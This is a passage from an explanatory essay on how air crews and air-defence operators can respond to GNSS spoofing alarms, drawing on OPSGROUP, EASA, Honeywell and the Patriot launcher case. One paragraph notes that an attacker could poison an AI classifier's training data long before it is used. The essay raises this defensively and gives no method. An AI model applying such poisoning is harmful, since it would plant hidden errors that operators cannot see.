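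When the alarm first sounds, the crew should climb, make the "GNSS PULL UP" call and check the aircraft's position during the climb. OPSGROUP advises crews to plan before the flight what they will do if the alarm repeats on the second approach. If radar and ground-based guidance then both confirm the aircraft is on the correct path, the crew has evidence it lacked the first time, and the airline's procedure determines whether it may disregard the alarm. Without that confirmation, the crew should climb again and go somewhere with safer terrain or better weather.

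It is usually harder to work out what an attacker could have reached when the aid uses AI. A GPS spoofer has to transmit from somewhere, and maps of recent interference show where. But a supplier or intruder could have altered a classifier's training data months before anyone used the classifier, and the operator can't see this from the console. In that case, an air-defence crew should doubt every label the model could have got wrong, and look for evidence that never passed through the model, such as raw radar altitude or a call to the other aircraft.

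### What if there are only seconds to act?

An operator with a missile or a hillside approaching can't work through six questions, and a procedure that requires it could cause a fatal delay. In the worked case, most of the thinking could be done before the alarm sounded. Engineers could already have established which functions depend on GPS, and the airline could have compared the consequences of each response and chosen one. The crew only had to recognise the alarm and know that they were in cloud near high ground.

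Designers and commanders have to do this work beforehand because nobody else has the time. Designers can sometimes remove the decision altogether. Honeywell's *Addressing the Jamming and Spoofing Challenge* describes planned terrain-warning software that would reject spoofed signals and could use other navigation sources for the look-ahead function. If it works, crews will hear fewer false alarms and have less reason to inhibit the system. Attackers may adapt, and crews will then need to know when the new software is unreliable.

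A rule decided in advance can still be a bad one. The Patriot commanders who put launchers on standby had decided in advance, and as a result an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. Such a rule needs to be tested with the people who will use it, under time pressure and with events it wasn't designed for. Operators also need to know the reason for the rule so that they can recognise when it doesn't fit. Hawley argues that crews trained by rote become brittle in the same way as the software they supervise.

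In aviation, much of this preparation is unfinished. In 2024, OPSGROUP found that crews had conflicting guidance, incomplete procedures and too little technical information about how their aircraft used GPS. EASA's 2026 action plan with Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, still listed updated guidance for crews and controllers as work to be done. Whether a pilot may inhibit a terrain alert in cruise still depends on the airline and the aircraft, even when the same transmitter is causing the alerts.
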